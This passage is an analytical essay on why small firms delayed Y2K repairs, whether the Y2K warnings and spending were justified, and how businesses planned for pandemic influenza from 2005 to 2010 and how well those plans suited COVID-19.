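Senators worried that small firms could not afford repairs. In March 1999 Congress passed a law creating a short-term loan programme for Y2K work (House Small Business Committee, *Small Business Y2K Readiness Act*, 1999). The Christian Science Monitor reported that $495 million of the $500 million the government set aside went unused, and blamed complacency rather than a lack of credit.

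Complacency is only one explanation. Five months before the law passed, Dennis had told the Senate committee that small firms could get credit about as easily as at any time in his 23 or 24 years of research. Hochberg had added that owners could already use all the SBA's ordinary loan programmes for Y2K repairs. The new loan was for firms that could not borrow elsewhere, and SBA (1999) required personal guarantees from all the principal owners.

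Most firms also needed only small sums. Of the owners who had acted by April 1998, 29% had spent nothing and another 39% had spent less than $5,000, while their median yearly spending on computers was usually $7,500. Few people would pledge their own assets for a bill they could pay out of the maintenance budget. The unused loan money is good evidence that a lack of credit did not hold firms back, but it is a poor measure of how many firms ignored the fault.

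### Why owners waited

Most owners who knew about Y2K did not consider it a serious problem for their business. In April 1998, 6% of them called it very serious and 23% somewhat serious. Those who were "very aware" were no more worried than the rest. Dennis concluded that more publicity about the fault would do little, and that campaigners should explain what could happen to an unprepared firm. Of the seven steps from warning to action, firms were stopping at the one where they judged whether the warning applied to them.

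Many of the small firms that waited may have judged correctly. Among exposed owners, 40% expected a malfunction to cost them less than 1% of sales while their systems were down. By late 1998, 89% of small firms said their most critical software was less than two years old, and Dennis thought routine upgrades had protected many of them by accident. Of the owners who had already acted, 34% considered the problem "not at all serious", and he suggested that some had checked their systems and found little wrong.

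His figures also allow a rough test of whether waiting made financial sense. He estimated that a typical exposed firm with yearly sales of $750,000 would lose $3,600 if its systems failed for a week. Suppose that repairs cost $2,000 in advance and $4,000 after a failure, when technicians are scarce. A firm that waits would lose $7,600 if its systems failed, so early repair is cheaper on average only if the chance of failure is above about 26%. If the firm instead lost 85% of its sales for three weeks, its total loss would be about $42,000, including the repair, and that threshold would fall to about 5%.

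About 15% of exposed owners expected to lose more than 70% of their sales or production during a failure. Waiting was much riskier for these firms, but only a quarter of them had acted and another 40% planned to. These last two figures come from just 52 interviews. The special committee thought that medium-sized firms might face the greatest danger, because they could not go back to paper as very small firms often could.

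Koskinen called the strategy "fix-on-failure" and said that in the worst case some firms would go out of business. Waiting would also hurt other firms, which an individual owner had little reason to consider. Every faulty system would fail at about the same time, so each firm that waited would lengthen the queue for technicians. Dennis warned that small firms would be behind large corporations in that queue.

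The owners who spoke to The Christian Science Monitor had done more than their remarks suggested. A paint shop owner in Missouri called Y2K "a lot of malarkey", but he paid a monthly fee to a software company that had recently installed a new system and told him it was compliant. A furniture dealer had only got assurances from the computer's manufacturer and from an employee's husband, who had upgraded the software. If everything crashed, he would have to count his stock by hand, which he planned to do in February anyway. A survey could easily record either man as having ignored the threat.

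### More news and less worry

The public became calmer as people heard more about Y2K. Gallup (1999) interviewed about 1,000 adults in each of several polls and repeated most of the questions in November 1999. The last row of the table is based on half of each later sample.

| | Dec 1998 | Mar 1999 | Aug 1999 | Nov 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard "a great deal" about Y2K | 39% | 56% | 64% | 70% |
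| Very or somewhat concerned | 56% | – | 36% | – |
| Expected major problems | 34% | 21% | 11% | 12% |
| Confident that the federal government would be ready | 68% | 73% | 81% | – |
| Confident that small businesses would be ready | 56% | 54% | 65% | – |
| Would probably stockpile food and water | 26% | 39% | 36% | 40% |

Awareness was higher than some officials believed. In October 1998 Bennett cited polls in which only 30% of Americans had heard of Y2K, but two months later 92% told Gallup that they had heard at least something about it.

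The table could be read as a sign of warning fatigue, since concern fell by 20 points in eight months while attention to Y2K rose. Attendance at public events also dropped. In Utne's *Leaders on Y2K Preparedness Gloomy Over Drop in Public Interest*, an organiser recalled drawing 5,000 people to a Y2K exhibition in Spokane in November 1998 and hardly anyone to a similar one in San Jose the following April.

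Other answers suggest that people had not tired of the warnings. The share who said they would stockpile food and water rose over the year. On 28 December 1999, 59% of adults called the warnings a necessary precaution and 38% an unnecessary overreaction, according to Gallup's *Public Skepticism About Extent of Y2K Computer Problems Proves Accurate* (2000). Yet most people expected to be fine, and 63% said they were unlikely to take any special precautions themselves.

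Reassurance explains the public's answers better than boredom does. Government agencies, utilities and banks had spent months telling people that the work was going well, and confidence in every level of government rose as concern fell. Campaigners for community preparedness also blamed the loss of interest on federal public relations rather than boredom. Regulators' ratings gave the reassurance some basis, at least for banks. But a shopkeeper could not learn from news about banks and power companies whether the computer in the back office was ready. The government was calming the public while urging small firms to hurry, and their owners heard both messages. NFIB's published results do not show whether the calmer message led any of them to put off repairs.

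The evidence best fits the explanation that small firms chose to fix on failure, because their doubts came before most of the warnings. In April 1998, two months before the SBA launched its main campaign, about 77% of small employers either thought the problem was minor or had not heard of it, so repeated government warnings cannot have worn down their concern. Warning fatigue is more plausible for the owners who dropped their plans during 1999, but the news may have reassured them instead, or they may have checked their equipment and found nothing wrong.

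Most of the small firms that waited had no serious problems. On 3 January 2000, the first working day of the year, the Commerce Department's help centre for small businesses took about 40 calls, no more than in the days before, according to Hoover's *Most small businesses win their Y2K gamble* (2000). Some callers had corrupted spreadsheets, but none said they could not ship goods or pay staff.

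## Whether the Y2K warnings were justified by what happened

The quiet start to 2000 could mean that the repairs had worked or that the fault had never been much of a threat. People who argued about this afterwards were often defending different claims. Some claimed only that the fault was real, and others that it was worth paying to fix critical systems, the ones an organisation cannot run without. The strongest claim, and the one that small firms heard, was that every organisation needed to act. The fault could have been real without every hotel needing a Y2K programme.

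### The argument that most of the money was wasted

The most developed critique came from Quiggin (2005), an Australian economist who had questioned the warnings in newspaper articles before 1 January 2000. In *The Y2K scare*, he argued that organisations should have thoroughly repaired their few critical systems and fixed the rest only when they failed, a strategy Koskinen called "fix-on-failure".

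Quiggin's main evidence was that countries and organisations that had done little to prepare had few problems. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and that November Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Yet Europe was clearly working normally before midnight reached New York. Schools and small firms that had ignored the fault also reopened with few problems. Quiggin rejected the reply that Italy had too few computers to be at risk, arguing that less advanced countries should have suffered most if old mainframes were the main danger.

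Quiggin also thought that failures in 1999 could help predict those in 2000, because some software calculates future dates and many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999. Gartner Group, a technology research firm, had estimated that 35% of failures would come in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. He knew of no critical failures in 1999, so his best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

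That estimate is more certain than the evidence allows. If faults surfaced at random, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 1999 even if three were expected, and an expected three in 1999 would imply five or six in 2000. Equipment that reads only the current date also could not have failed before 2000. Still, five or six critical failures would have been far less than the general collapse some people predicted.

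Quiggin attributed the spending to managers' incentives. A manager who argued for waiting would get little credit for being right and a lot of blame if a system failed, while one who repaired everything could say that the repairs had prevented problems. The risk of lawsuits made this imbalance worse, especially in the United States, and Quiggin thought that risk helped explain why English-speaking countries worried most.

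The National Academies' *Managing ICT Risk*, a study of the US Air Force's Y2K work, supports him on this point. Staff had to show "due diligence", which nobody had formally defined, and one audit agency's position was "If it's got power, check it." One unit checked whether a Toyota Land Cruiser was Y2K compliant. The Air Force may have changed up to half the items in its computer inventory, but probably only 2% to 5% of other equipment. Many technical managers thought the effort excessive, while senior leaders considered any disruption unacceptable.

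These incentives explain overspending by large institutions better than overspending by small firms, whose owners paid for repairs themselves and often waited. According to The Caterer's *Hoteliers angry over millennium bug hype*, many British hoteliers took no action. One exception was the general manager of a 95-bedroom London hotel, who spent almost £500,000 and later called the scaremongering a con.

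### What the preparations cost

Nobody knows how much organisations spent on Y2K. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem collected several estimates for the United States and the world, and Quiggin gives the official estimate for Australia.

| Area | Who made the estimate | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| World | International Data Corporation (IDC), a market research firm | $320 billion |
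| World | A Newsweek journalist | $500 billion |
| United States | Commerce Department | About $100 billion |
| United States | IDC | $134 billion |
| United States | Gartner Group | $150–225 billion |
| Australia | Australian government | A$12 billion |

The highest American figure is more than twice the lowest. Some estimates for Britain ran from £25 billion to £35 billion, and a member of the British campaign called them "wildly speculative" in Marketing Week's *Millennium bug immunisation has given UK technological edge*. Quiggin himself suspected that the Australian total was too high, because the federal government, though large and thorough, had spent only A$530 million on its own systems.

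These totals overstate the extra cost of Y2K, because organisations would have made some of the purchases anyway. One Air Force unit, for example, replaced generators dating back to 1948. But they also leave out the harm that repairs and replacements did. Lamonts Apparel, an American chain of 38 department stores, partly blamed unexpected Y2K costs when it filed for bankruptcy protection.

Even if officials had accepted Quiggin's argument, much of the money would already have been spent. He thought the evidence for waiting was sufficient early in 1999 and decisive by the middle of the year. IDC estimated that the United States spent $34 billion in 1999. If that figure is comparable with IDC's estimate of $134 billion in total, about three-quarters of the spending came earlier.

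### What the tests found

Engineers could test how an unrepaired system would behave by setting its clock forward to the end of 1999. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes some of the results. Thomas had led the international Y2K services of the consultancy Deloitte & Touche, so he knew the work closely but had also earned his living from it.

In 1997, Chrysler set the clocks at an assembly plant forward to the end of 1999 as a test, and the security system would not let anyone in or out. A Swedish nuclear reactor's computers failed to recognise the date and shut the reactor down. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. BP Exploration told its consultants that one error they had found on its oil platforms justified the whole programme.

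Tests like these are the best evidence that the fault was real in important systems, but they are weaker evidence of how much damage it would have done. The Swedish reactor shut down, as designers want a dangerous machine to do when its controls fail. Quiggin had made this point about critical systems in general.

Dangerous faults were also rare. The food company Kraft tested 832 of the controllers that run its factory machinery. About 83 used dates, and about three of those had a problem, or 0.4% of the total. But Kraft would have had to destroy any food that a faulty controller might have undercooked, and it could not find the three without checking the rest.

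The special committee reported that in late 1998 and early 1999 analysts expected 2% to 3% of the chips built into other equipment to fail, but tests in the last quarter of 1999 indicated that 0.001% would. The committee said the spending was justified by what it had known in 1998 and early 1999. This is a fair defence of decisions made at that time, but it does not show that all the work was necessary.

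Quiggin thought it very unlikely that built-in systems depended critically on the date, since changing the battery would reset the date, but at least one did. On 31 December 1996, the 366th day of a leap year, the control software at an aluminium plant subtracted 366 from 366. It could not handle a result of zero, so it shut the plant down and damaged equipment. Staff at a sister plant heard in time to switch to manual control, which saved millions of dollars.

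### The failures that happened

Hundreds of systems failed in 2000, though most of the problems were minor and soon fixed. The special committee listed a small trucking firm in Portland that lost access to all its accounts because it had not installed software updates. Some shops charged customers twice because they had not installed a free update to their card-payment software. Repairs also caused problems, including a botched fix that stopped the Pentagon processing satellite intelligence for two and a half hours.

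The worst documented harm in Britain was at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield. Its laboratory used a program written in-house 12 years earlier to estimate each pregnant woman's chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome. From January 2000 the program calculated the women's ages wrongly. Chozos's *Error handling in NHS screening programmes*, which draws on the official inquiry, reports that the program placed 158 high-risk women in the low-risk group. Chozos says two of them had babies with Down's syndrome and two had late abortions. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* reports 150 wrong results, four babies born with Down's syndrome and two late abortions.

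A senior nurse at another hospital noticed within two weeks that the laboratory was reporting too few high-risk results. She raised the problem at least three times in January, but laboratory staff had tested the program for Y2K and believed it was sound. A midwife at a third hospital also reported concerns that spring. Staff examined the software in late May, and found and fixed the fault in 37 minutes.

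Fixing on failure works only if somebody notices the failure while its effects can still be reversed. A wrong risk estimate is harder to notice than a crashed till because it looks like any other result. The Sheffield laboratory had acted on the warnings by carrying out a Y2K test, but the test gave staff a reason to dismiss the nurse's evidence.

### Why the available comparisons do not settle it

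Nobody ran an experiment to test whether the Y2K repairs were worth their cost. A good one would have had a random half of a group of similar organisations repair their systems, then compared the cost of the repairs with the losses from all failures in both halves, including those that firms kept quiet. To measure the value of suppliers' updates as well, it would have had to withhold them from some organisations. According to Quiggin, neither the Australian nor the American government compared costs with benefits afterwards. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations had helped to create, said that the work had averted significant disruption, but the Center had coordinated that work.

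The comparison between countries is weaker than it looks because Italy did more to prepare than is commonly believed. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* reports that the £1.6 million cited as Italy's spending covered only the running costs of a coordination office, and that Italian businesses and departments had spent billions. IDC's figures for 1999 work out at spending of $97 per telephone line in Italy and $195 in the United States. These figures probably overstate Italy's overall effort relative to America's, because American organisations had done much of their work before 1999. Russia did spend far less than Britain, and many organisations there simply turned their clocks back.

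Lower spending also did not always mean fewer repairs. In 1996 firms expected to pay $1 or $2 to fix each line of business software, but better tools eventually cut this to a few cents. Organisations that started late got tools that others had already paid to develop. Suppliers also sent corrected software to customers who had done nothing about Y2K themselves.

Quiggin asked why Australia should not have waited too, if Italy could wait and benefit from other countries' work. Not every country could have waited, because suppliers wrote the updates when important customers demanded them. This reason supports the spending by suppliers and large customers, but it does not show that a small shop needed its own Y2K programme, since the update would have existed anyway.

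Failures are also hard to count. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, reported none to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, although news services had reported incidents in many of them. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* quotes Senator Bennett as saying that many people overseas had been too embarrassed to talk about their problems. Such underreporting might hide a broken payroll system, but not a national power cut.

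Firms in the same country had more in common than firms in different countries, but many of those that did nothing had little to fix. Their experience is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened to a firm that left an old stock-control system unrepaired. The President's Council also pointed out that companies rarely report faults they fix quickly. In surveys before 1 January 2000, over 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K glitches, and the public had heard about almost none of them.

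Anderson (1999) offers a better comparison in *The Millennium Bug* because he looked at the systems themselves. He reported on the Y2K survey at Cambridge University, where he taught computer security. More than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, many of them about the size of a small or medium-sized firm, listed their systems and then tested them or asked the suppliers about them.

In July 1998 Anderson told the university there was about a 5% chance of serious national disruption. By December 1999 he had concluded that none of the faults found would have seriously affected the university's work, even if nobody had looked for them until January. Most non-compliant systems only needed someone to reset the date. Departments had to replace some equipment, including two door-access systems, but he noted that a metal lock would have been enough and taken half an hour to fit. He concluded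 that the government's campaign for small firms was misplaced and that the average owner who did nothing was acting rationally.

Anderson wrote this three weeks before the date, without the benefit of hindsight. His finding depended on suppliers, however, whose software updates had already protected the university's most expensive equipment. A university can also postpone its teaching, which a firm with orders to fill cannot do. The Sheffield program also shows that a survey relying on users and their tests can miss a fault that nobody recognises.

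### Who needed to act

The dispute is narrower than its tone suggests. Quiggin agreed that critical systems needed repair and, looking back after 25 years, described the work as a success from the point of view of programmers in large organisations with such systems. Thomas accepted that suppliers, consultants and others had exaggerated the threat to some extent, but thought this was partly necessary to get people's attention.

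The evidence supports asking firms to check important software with their suppliers, install any free updates and keep a way of working on paper, but not telling every firm that it was in danger. The Portland trucking firm would have benefited from that advice, and a hotel with nothing to fix would have lost only an hour or two. Action 2000's help sheets came close to this advice, but its leaflet headed "Your business is in danger" went further than the evidence justified.

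A general alert gave trucking firms and hotels the same warning, so some exaggeration of the risk to most recipients was hard to avoid. The Australian Treasury took a calmer view before 2000. According to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, it noted that firms knew exactly when the problem would come and could plan around it. It thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of business and consumer confidence.

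### How Y2K came to look like a hoax

Payment cards illustrate the preparedness paradox. Visa found that 10% of its card machines could not handle cards that expired after 1999. It asked banks to stop issuing such cards for a while, and then prepared to fine banks whose machines still rejected them. A shopper whose card worked normally in January 2000 could not tell whether the machine had been repaired or had never been faulty.

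In late December 1999, card machines that HSBC had supplied to British shops began rejecting valid cards, because they looked four working days ahead and failed to recognise the year 2000. Retailers said they had lost $5 million in sales. The failure gave some idea of what could have happened if more systems had gone unfixed.

The paradox cannot show that any particular repair was useful. A firm that had paid for a needless replacement also had a quiet January, and could credit its spending. The tests and what happened at unprepared organisations are better evidence of whether repairs were needed.

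Many people quickly settled on an explanation. On 6 January 2000, Rankin (2000) noted in the New Zealand column *Rankin On Thursday* that some were already calling the bug a conspiracy by computer consultants. He disagreed and thought the benefits had exceeded the costs. On 25 January, Margaret Beckett told Parliament that the spending had been good value for money, and the MP Andrew Robathan replied, "what bug?" (Hansard, 2000).

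Several writers have said that this memory made later warnings less persuasive. A 2009 Slate article, in which the Australian researcher Aidan Davison described the preparedness paradox, suggested that Y2K had made it harder to act on climate change. An article in The Conversation said that climate change deniers and anti-vaccination activists often cite Y2K as a reason to distrust experts. Thomas made a similar complaint about climate change.

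These accounts show that people have used Y2K as an argument, but not that it changed anyone's mind. In *An echo of Y2K*, Quiggin (2009) noticed that most self-described global warming sceptics had gone along with the Y2K warnings beforehand and began citing Y2K as a false alarm only after the date had passed. This suggests that people who already doubted climate science had found a convenient example.

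None of these writers measured whether people believed later warnings less. Researchers could have tested this by comparing how similar firms responded to the next government campaign, depending on whether they had spent heavily on Y2K or waited. Without such a comparison, a cry-wolf effect from Y2K is plausible but unproven.

### The gains that organisations claimed

Defenders of the programme also pointed to benefits that did not depend on the size of the threat. The special committee said many firms and agencies had found that their lists of computer systems were inaccurate or missing, and some had documented their systems for the first time. Before Y2K the US Defense Department did not know how many critical systems it had. Thomas said company boards had learned how much they relied on computers, and the UK Government included an appendix on benefits and lessons in its report.

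Most of these claims came from people who had run the work, many of them within months of the date change. The study of the Air Force gives a more mixed picture. Y2K revealed that some bases could not find their plans for operating through a disruption, and that many plans amounted to going back to pen and paper. Leaders then had to plan for the failure of systems outside their control, such as local power and telephone networks.

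The Air Force did little to keep these gains. Its information warfare staff warned that knowledge of its systems could decay very quickly without continued funding. They also said the Air Force had handed the protection of critical infrastructure back to its computing staff, who were facing the same struggles again.

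## Pandemic influenza planning for businesses, 2005 to 2009, and the test of COVID-19

In 2005 governments began asking firms to prepare for widespread staff absence. The reason was H5N1, a strain of bird flu that had been spreading through poultry in Asia since 2003 and reached Europe in October 2005. People caught it from birds and hardly ever from one another, but about half of those with a confirmed infection had died. Health officials feared that the virus would change and begin to spread easily between people. It could then cause a pandemic, in which many workers would be ill or looking after relatives at the same time.

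Firms could fix Y2K faults in advance, but they could not prevent a pandemic or know when one would arrive. They could only plan how to keep working with fewer people. Some had continuity plans left over from Y2K, but British plans still dealt mainly with machines and buildings. *Business Continuity Management* (Woodman, 2006), a report for the Chartered Management Institute (CMI), a professional body for British managers, found that 67% of continuity plans covered a loss of IT and 51% covered a loss of people.

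### What governments asked firms to do

The American government approached the heads of large companies first. On 6 December 2005 the secretaries of commerce, health and homeland security asked business leaders to help firms prepare, in a letter published by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) as *Pandemic Flu Business Letter* (2005). According to HHS, the secretaries also presented a planning checklist to chief executives at a meeting of the Business Roundtable, an association of leading companies. The Congressional Budget Office published an estimate of a pandemic's economic effects in the same week, according to CIDRAP's *HHS urges business to plan for pandemic as economic impacts assessed*.

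HHS's *Business Pandemic Influenza Planning Checklist* lists 35 tasks for large businesses, each to be marked "not started", "in progress" or "completed".

| Subject | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The business | 9 | Identify the employees and suppliers it cannot work without |
| Employees and customers | 6 | Allow for absences, including those caused by school closures |
| Policies during a pandemic | 6 | Set sick-leave rules that do not punish people for staying at home |
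| Resources | 3 | Improve computer systems so that more staff can work from home |
| Communication with employees | 7 | Prepare for fear and rumours |
| Outside organisations | 4 | Share plans with insurers and local hospitals |

The checklist helps with one of the seven steps from warning to action, learning what to do. But HHS did not rank the 35 tasks or suggest how many absences to expect. It also did not offer doubters a minimum precaution, which Sandman had recommended for Y2K. A small-firm owner who doubted the threat had little use for a list that long, which included appointing a pandemic coordinator.

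The British Cabinet Office published guidance for businesses in *Contingency Planning for a Possible Influenza Pandemic*. It advised large employers that could move staff between jobs to prepare for absences of up to 15%, on top of normal absence, during a peak of two or three weeks, according to *Emergency and business continuity planning for ‘avian’ flu*, a note to clients from the law firm CMS.

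Officials changed the number several times. It was 20% in early 2007 (Woodman, 2007, *Business Continuity Management*), back to 15% a year later (Woodman, 2008, *Business Continuity Management 2008*), and 15% to 20% by January 2009 (Woodman and Kumar, 2009, *A Decade of Living Dangerously*). Officials told small firms, and large ones that depended on small teams, to plan for 30% to 35%.

Small teams have reason to plan for a higher rate of absence than large ones, even if absences are random. If each person has a 15% chance of being away, a team of four has about an 11% chance of losing at least half its staff at once, while a department of 100 would almost never do so. The small team's risk is higher still in practice, because colleagues infect each other.

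From May 2006 the Civil Contingencies Act also required local councils to promote continuity planning to businesses. In CMI's surveys from 2007 to 2010, only between 23% and 32% of managers knew of the guidance from their council or its local emergency-planning partnership. In 2009, 36% of managers in large organisations knew of it, compared with 15% in small ones, which councils were better placed to reach than the Cabinet Office was.

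### How many firms made a plan

CMI asked its members every year from 2006 to 2010 whether their organisation had a plan for an influenza pandemic. The Cabinet Office co-sponsored most of the surveys. *Disruption & Resilience* (Woodman and Hutchings, 2010) reports the 2010 result, the only one from after the H1N1 "swine flu" pandemic began in spring 2009.

| Survey date | Questionnaires sent | Replies | No pandemic plan | Plan "robust" or "very robust" | No plan, small organisations |
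|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2006 | 10,000 | 1,150 | 43% | 16% | 52% |
| January 2007 | 10,600 | 1,257 | 43% | 19% | 58% |
| January 2008 | 10,600 | 754 | 37% | 20% | 50% |
| January 2009 | 15,000 | 1,012 | 38% | 19% | 53% |
| Early 2010 | 15,000 | 903 | 21% | 31% | – |

The executive summary of the 2009 report mistakenly gives 53% as the share of all organisations without a plan. The correct figure is 38%.

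The share of organisations without a plan fell by only five percentage points over three years of guidance. Even that fall may come from a change in who replied, because the response rate dropped from 12% to 7% over the same period. The share fell by 17 points in the following year, when a pandemic arrived. The outbreak, and the news coverage and government advice that came with it, probably prompted more organisations to plan than all the earlier warnings.

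Most of the managers were concerned about a pandemic. In 2006, 92% expected at least moderate disruption if 15% of staff were away during the peak, but only 56% had any kind of plan. In January 2009, 57% named human disease as a risk that particularly worried them, almost as many as named electronic attack (58%). Mike Emmott of the Chartered Institute of Personnel and Development, the professional body for human resources staff, gave two reasons for the lack of planning in Personnel Today's *Swine flu plans could save your business says CIPD*. Firms were busy with the recession, and their standard response was "what can you do about it?" If Emmott was right, many firms believed the warning but did not work out a response, which a checklist should have helped them do.

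Some organisations that did plan had not used the government's figure. In 2006, 35% of organisations with plans for losing staff in a pandemic were preparing for absences of 10% or less, and in 2009 the share was 21%.

The rise in planning during 2009 also overstates how well prepared organisations were. By early 2010, 79% of managers reported some kind of influenza plan, but only 49% had a continuity plan for their critical activities, and 31% had no plan for losing employees. Many of the influenza plans must therefore have been about hygiene. Of the organisations' measures, the figures were 61% for passing on government guidelines, 60% for providing extra hand-washing facilities and 54% for putting up signs. Only 14% had encouraged staff to work from home. These were reasonable, cheap steps against a mild virus, but they would not have kept an office running with a third of its staff away.

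CMI surveyed individual managers who belonged to a professional body, and large organisations employ more managers, so the surveys probably overstate the share of firms that had plans. Managers could also be unaware of their firm's plan, though such a plan would be of little use to them.

American evidence from the same period is similar. In *Business Preparedness for Novel Influenza A (H1N1)*, SteelFisher and Blendon (2009) reported a Harvard School of Public Health telephone poll of human resources staff at 1,057 businesses with at least 20 employees. The poll ran from 16 July to 12 August 2009, after the first wave of H1N1 and before the expected autumn wave. Of these businesses, 84% were concerned that a serious outbreak would harm them and 60% had discussed its effects, but no more than 31% had written or changed an emergency plan.

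The poll's most quoted result was that only a third of the businesses thought they could avoid severe problems if half their staff were away for two weeks. KPBS's *Harvard Study* (2009) reported that four in five expected severe problems if half were away for a month. Half is well above even the British figure for small teams. Yang's *Firms Expect H1N1 To Affect Operations*, a Harvard student newspaper article, gives the more relevant result that about 56% thought they could cope for two weeks with 30% away. The businesses were predicting their own performance, and few had any experience to base their predictions on.

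HHS had asked businesses for generous sick leave rules, but few firms in the poll expected to change their leave policies in a serious outbreak. Among those offering sick leave, almost two-thirds required a doctor's note before someone could return from a contagious illness. During a pandemic, that rule would send recovered workers to doctors' surgeries already busy with sick patients.

More than four-fifths of the firms said they would probably turn to federal agencies' websites, such as that of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or to local health departments for information. Few British businesses in DSIT's cyber security survey had sought advice from a public body. The two results are not directly comparable, since one question was about intentions and the other about behaviour. But firms may also accept that a government health agency knows about influenza while doubting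 that an official knows about their computers.

### Size, and whether anyone had tested the plan

Large organisations were much more likely than small ones to have a plan. In 2006, 26% of organisations with more than 5,000 employees had none, compared with 52% of those with fewer than 50. The difference did not narrow much before H1N1 arrived, since 53% of small organisations still had no plan in January 2009.

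CMI first asked organisations without continuity arrangements for their reasons in 2011. *Managing Threats in a Dangerous World* (Woodman and Hutchings, 2011) reports that 41% of these organisations said they rarely suffered much disruption, and 41% said they dealt with it when it happened. Far fewer mentioned expense or complexity. These answers resemble the fix-on-failure strategy of small American firms before Y2K. They may be sensible for a five-person business, where the owner already knows who can do whose job and a written document would add little. A firm with 200 staff and several sites cannot rely on one person's memory in the same way.

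A written plan is also weak evidence of readiness unless someone has tested it. Testing was one of the 35 tasks on the American checklist. CMI's surveys covered tests of continuity plans in general, not of pandemic plans.

| | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations with a continuity plan | 49% | 48% | 47% | 52% | 49% |
| Of these, tested it at least once a year | 37% | 50% | 49% | 57% | 48% |
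| Of those that tested, found shortcomings | 79% | 80% | 78% | 75% | 70% |

In 2010, about a quarter of organisations had a continuity plan that they tested every year. Most tests exposed faults. One health and social care manager told CMI that a rehearsal had shown that a back-up generator did not work. Organisations that never tested their plans were probably no better at writing them, so most untested plans probably contained faults nobody had found.

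Of the organisations that rehearsed in 2010, 73% held tabletop discussions and 22% ran a full emergency scenario. A senior manager in the defence industry said that bosses were reluctant to risk disrupting current work with a full test. In each survey from 2006 to 2010, between 9% and 15% of managers whose tests had found shortcomings said nobody had dealt with them. A director at a large utility described a power failure during which staff discovered that the company had never carried out a recommendation from an earlier review.

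In 2006, 2007 and 2008, 94% of managers who had used their plans agreed that the plans had reduced disruption. But these managers could not know how much disruption they would have faced without a plan, and some were judging plans they had helped to write.

### The mild pandemic and the charge of exaggeration

The World Health Organization declared H1N1 a pandemic on 11 June 2009. In July the UK government published a "reasonable worst case" of 65,000 deaths. By the following spring, the UK had officially counted 457 deaths. Swine flu caused some disruption in 56% of the organisations in CMI's 2010 survey, but only 3% called the disruption significant. Snow in the same winter significantly disrupted 35%.

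Critics accused the WHO and governments of frightening people and wasting money on vaccines and antiviral drugs. In June 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe criticised the handling of the pandemic on these grounds. An investigation in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, reported that some of the experts behind the WHO's pandemic guidance had received money from drug companies.

Two official reviews largely rejected the more serious charges. Deirdre Hine, a former chief medical officer for Wales, reviewed the British response for the government in 2010. She judged the response, which cost about £1.2 billion, to be proportionate and effective. She was less satisfied with the use of the worst case, which much of the press had treated as a forecast, and with the expectation that modellers could predict the pandemic's course before they had enough data.

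Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, chaired the review committee, which reported to the WHO in 2011. The committee found no evidence of malfeasance or of commercial influence on the WHO's decisions. It criticised the WHO for lacking a consistent measure of pandemic severity and for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret, which had fed suspicion. It also concluded that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic.

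Both reviews concentrated on governments, health services and the WHO, so they are little help in judging the advice to firms. That advice was defensible given what officials knew in 2005 and 2006. They were preparing firms for a virus like H5N1, which killed many of the people it infected, and nobody could have known in early 2009 that the next pandemic would be mild. The planning figures for absence were also modest compared with the headline figure of 65,000 deaths.

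The preparedness paradox cannot explain much of the quiet outcome. Repairs could have prevented Y2K failures, but employers' planning could not make a virus less deadly. Hand-washing, staying at home and vaccination may have slowed its spread a little. Encouragement from employers may have increased vaccination. In a later poll, 29% of employees whose companies encouraged vaccination got the H1N1 vaccine, compared with 9% of other employees (Harvard Opinion Research Program, 2010). But companies that encouraged it, such as hospitals, may have had staff who were more willing to accept it.

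### Whether planning declined afterwards

In CMI's 2011 survey of 1,053 British managers, a year after the pandemic, 63% agreed that the threat from swine flu had been overstated, and 20% thought influenza was a significant risk to their organisation that year.

A cry-wolf effect would produce this sort of opinion, but the managers' reported actions are less consistent with one. In the same survey, 24% said the pandemic had led them to improve their continuity arrangements. A year earlier, 40% said they had come to see pandemic influenza as a greater risk, and 4% as a smaller one. Someone can reasonably believe both that officials overstated the danger of one virus and that a worse one may come. In the 2010 Harvard poll, half of American employees said H1N1 had left their company better prepared for another serious outbreak.

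General continuity planning kept growing. The share of organisations with arrangements rose from 49% in 2010 to 58% in 2011 and 63% in 2013, according to *Weathering the storm* (Musgrave and Woodman, 2013). Snow is a more likely cause of this growth than influenza. Extreme weather was the most common disruption in each of those surveys, and in 2013, 56% of managers said their organisation had formalised its severe weather arrangements after three hard winters.

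These surveys don't show whether pandemic plans fell out of use. CMI stopped asking after 2010 whether organisations had one, and a firm could easily have kept its H1N1 plan without using or updating it. Attention had moved to other threats, however. The Business Continuity Institute's *Horizon Scan 2013 Survey Report* (2013), a survey of continuity specialists, listed the five leading threats as cyber attacks, data breaches, IT and telecoms failures, interrupted utilities and bad weather. A future pandemic remained a concern but was not among them.

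Some of the guidance stayed in use without being updated. A US agriculture department document for 2027 still includes the checklist, marked version 3.6, that HHS (2005) issued in December 2005. The checklist predates COVID-19, a far larger pandemic than any firm had experienced when HHS wrote it.

### Whether the plans suited COVID-19

COVID-19 reached businesses in early 2020, about ten years after CMI last asked about pandemic plans. Firms had planned for the disruption described in the British guidance, a peak of two or three weeks in which between 15% and 35% of their staff would be absent. In March 2020 the government instead ordered most shops, pubs and restaurants to close, and plans to cover for absent staff did not help businesses that could not open.

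Illness itself kept fewer people off work than planners had feared. According to official figures, UK sickness absence in 2020 was 1.8% of working hours, the lowest since records began in 1995. This annual average hides the worst weeks, and staff on furlough, the scheme under which the government paid most of their wages, did not count as sick. Lockdown also reduced infections, and without it absence might have been much closer to the planning figures.

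The American checklist was a better match. HHS had asked firms to prepare for working from home, keeping people apart, limits on travel, and restrictions on gatherings that would change demand. A company that had completed these tasks would have had a head start on most of what it needed to do in March 2020.

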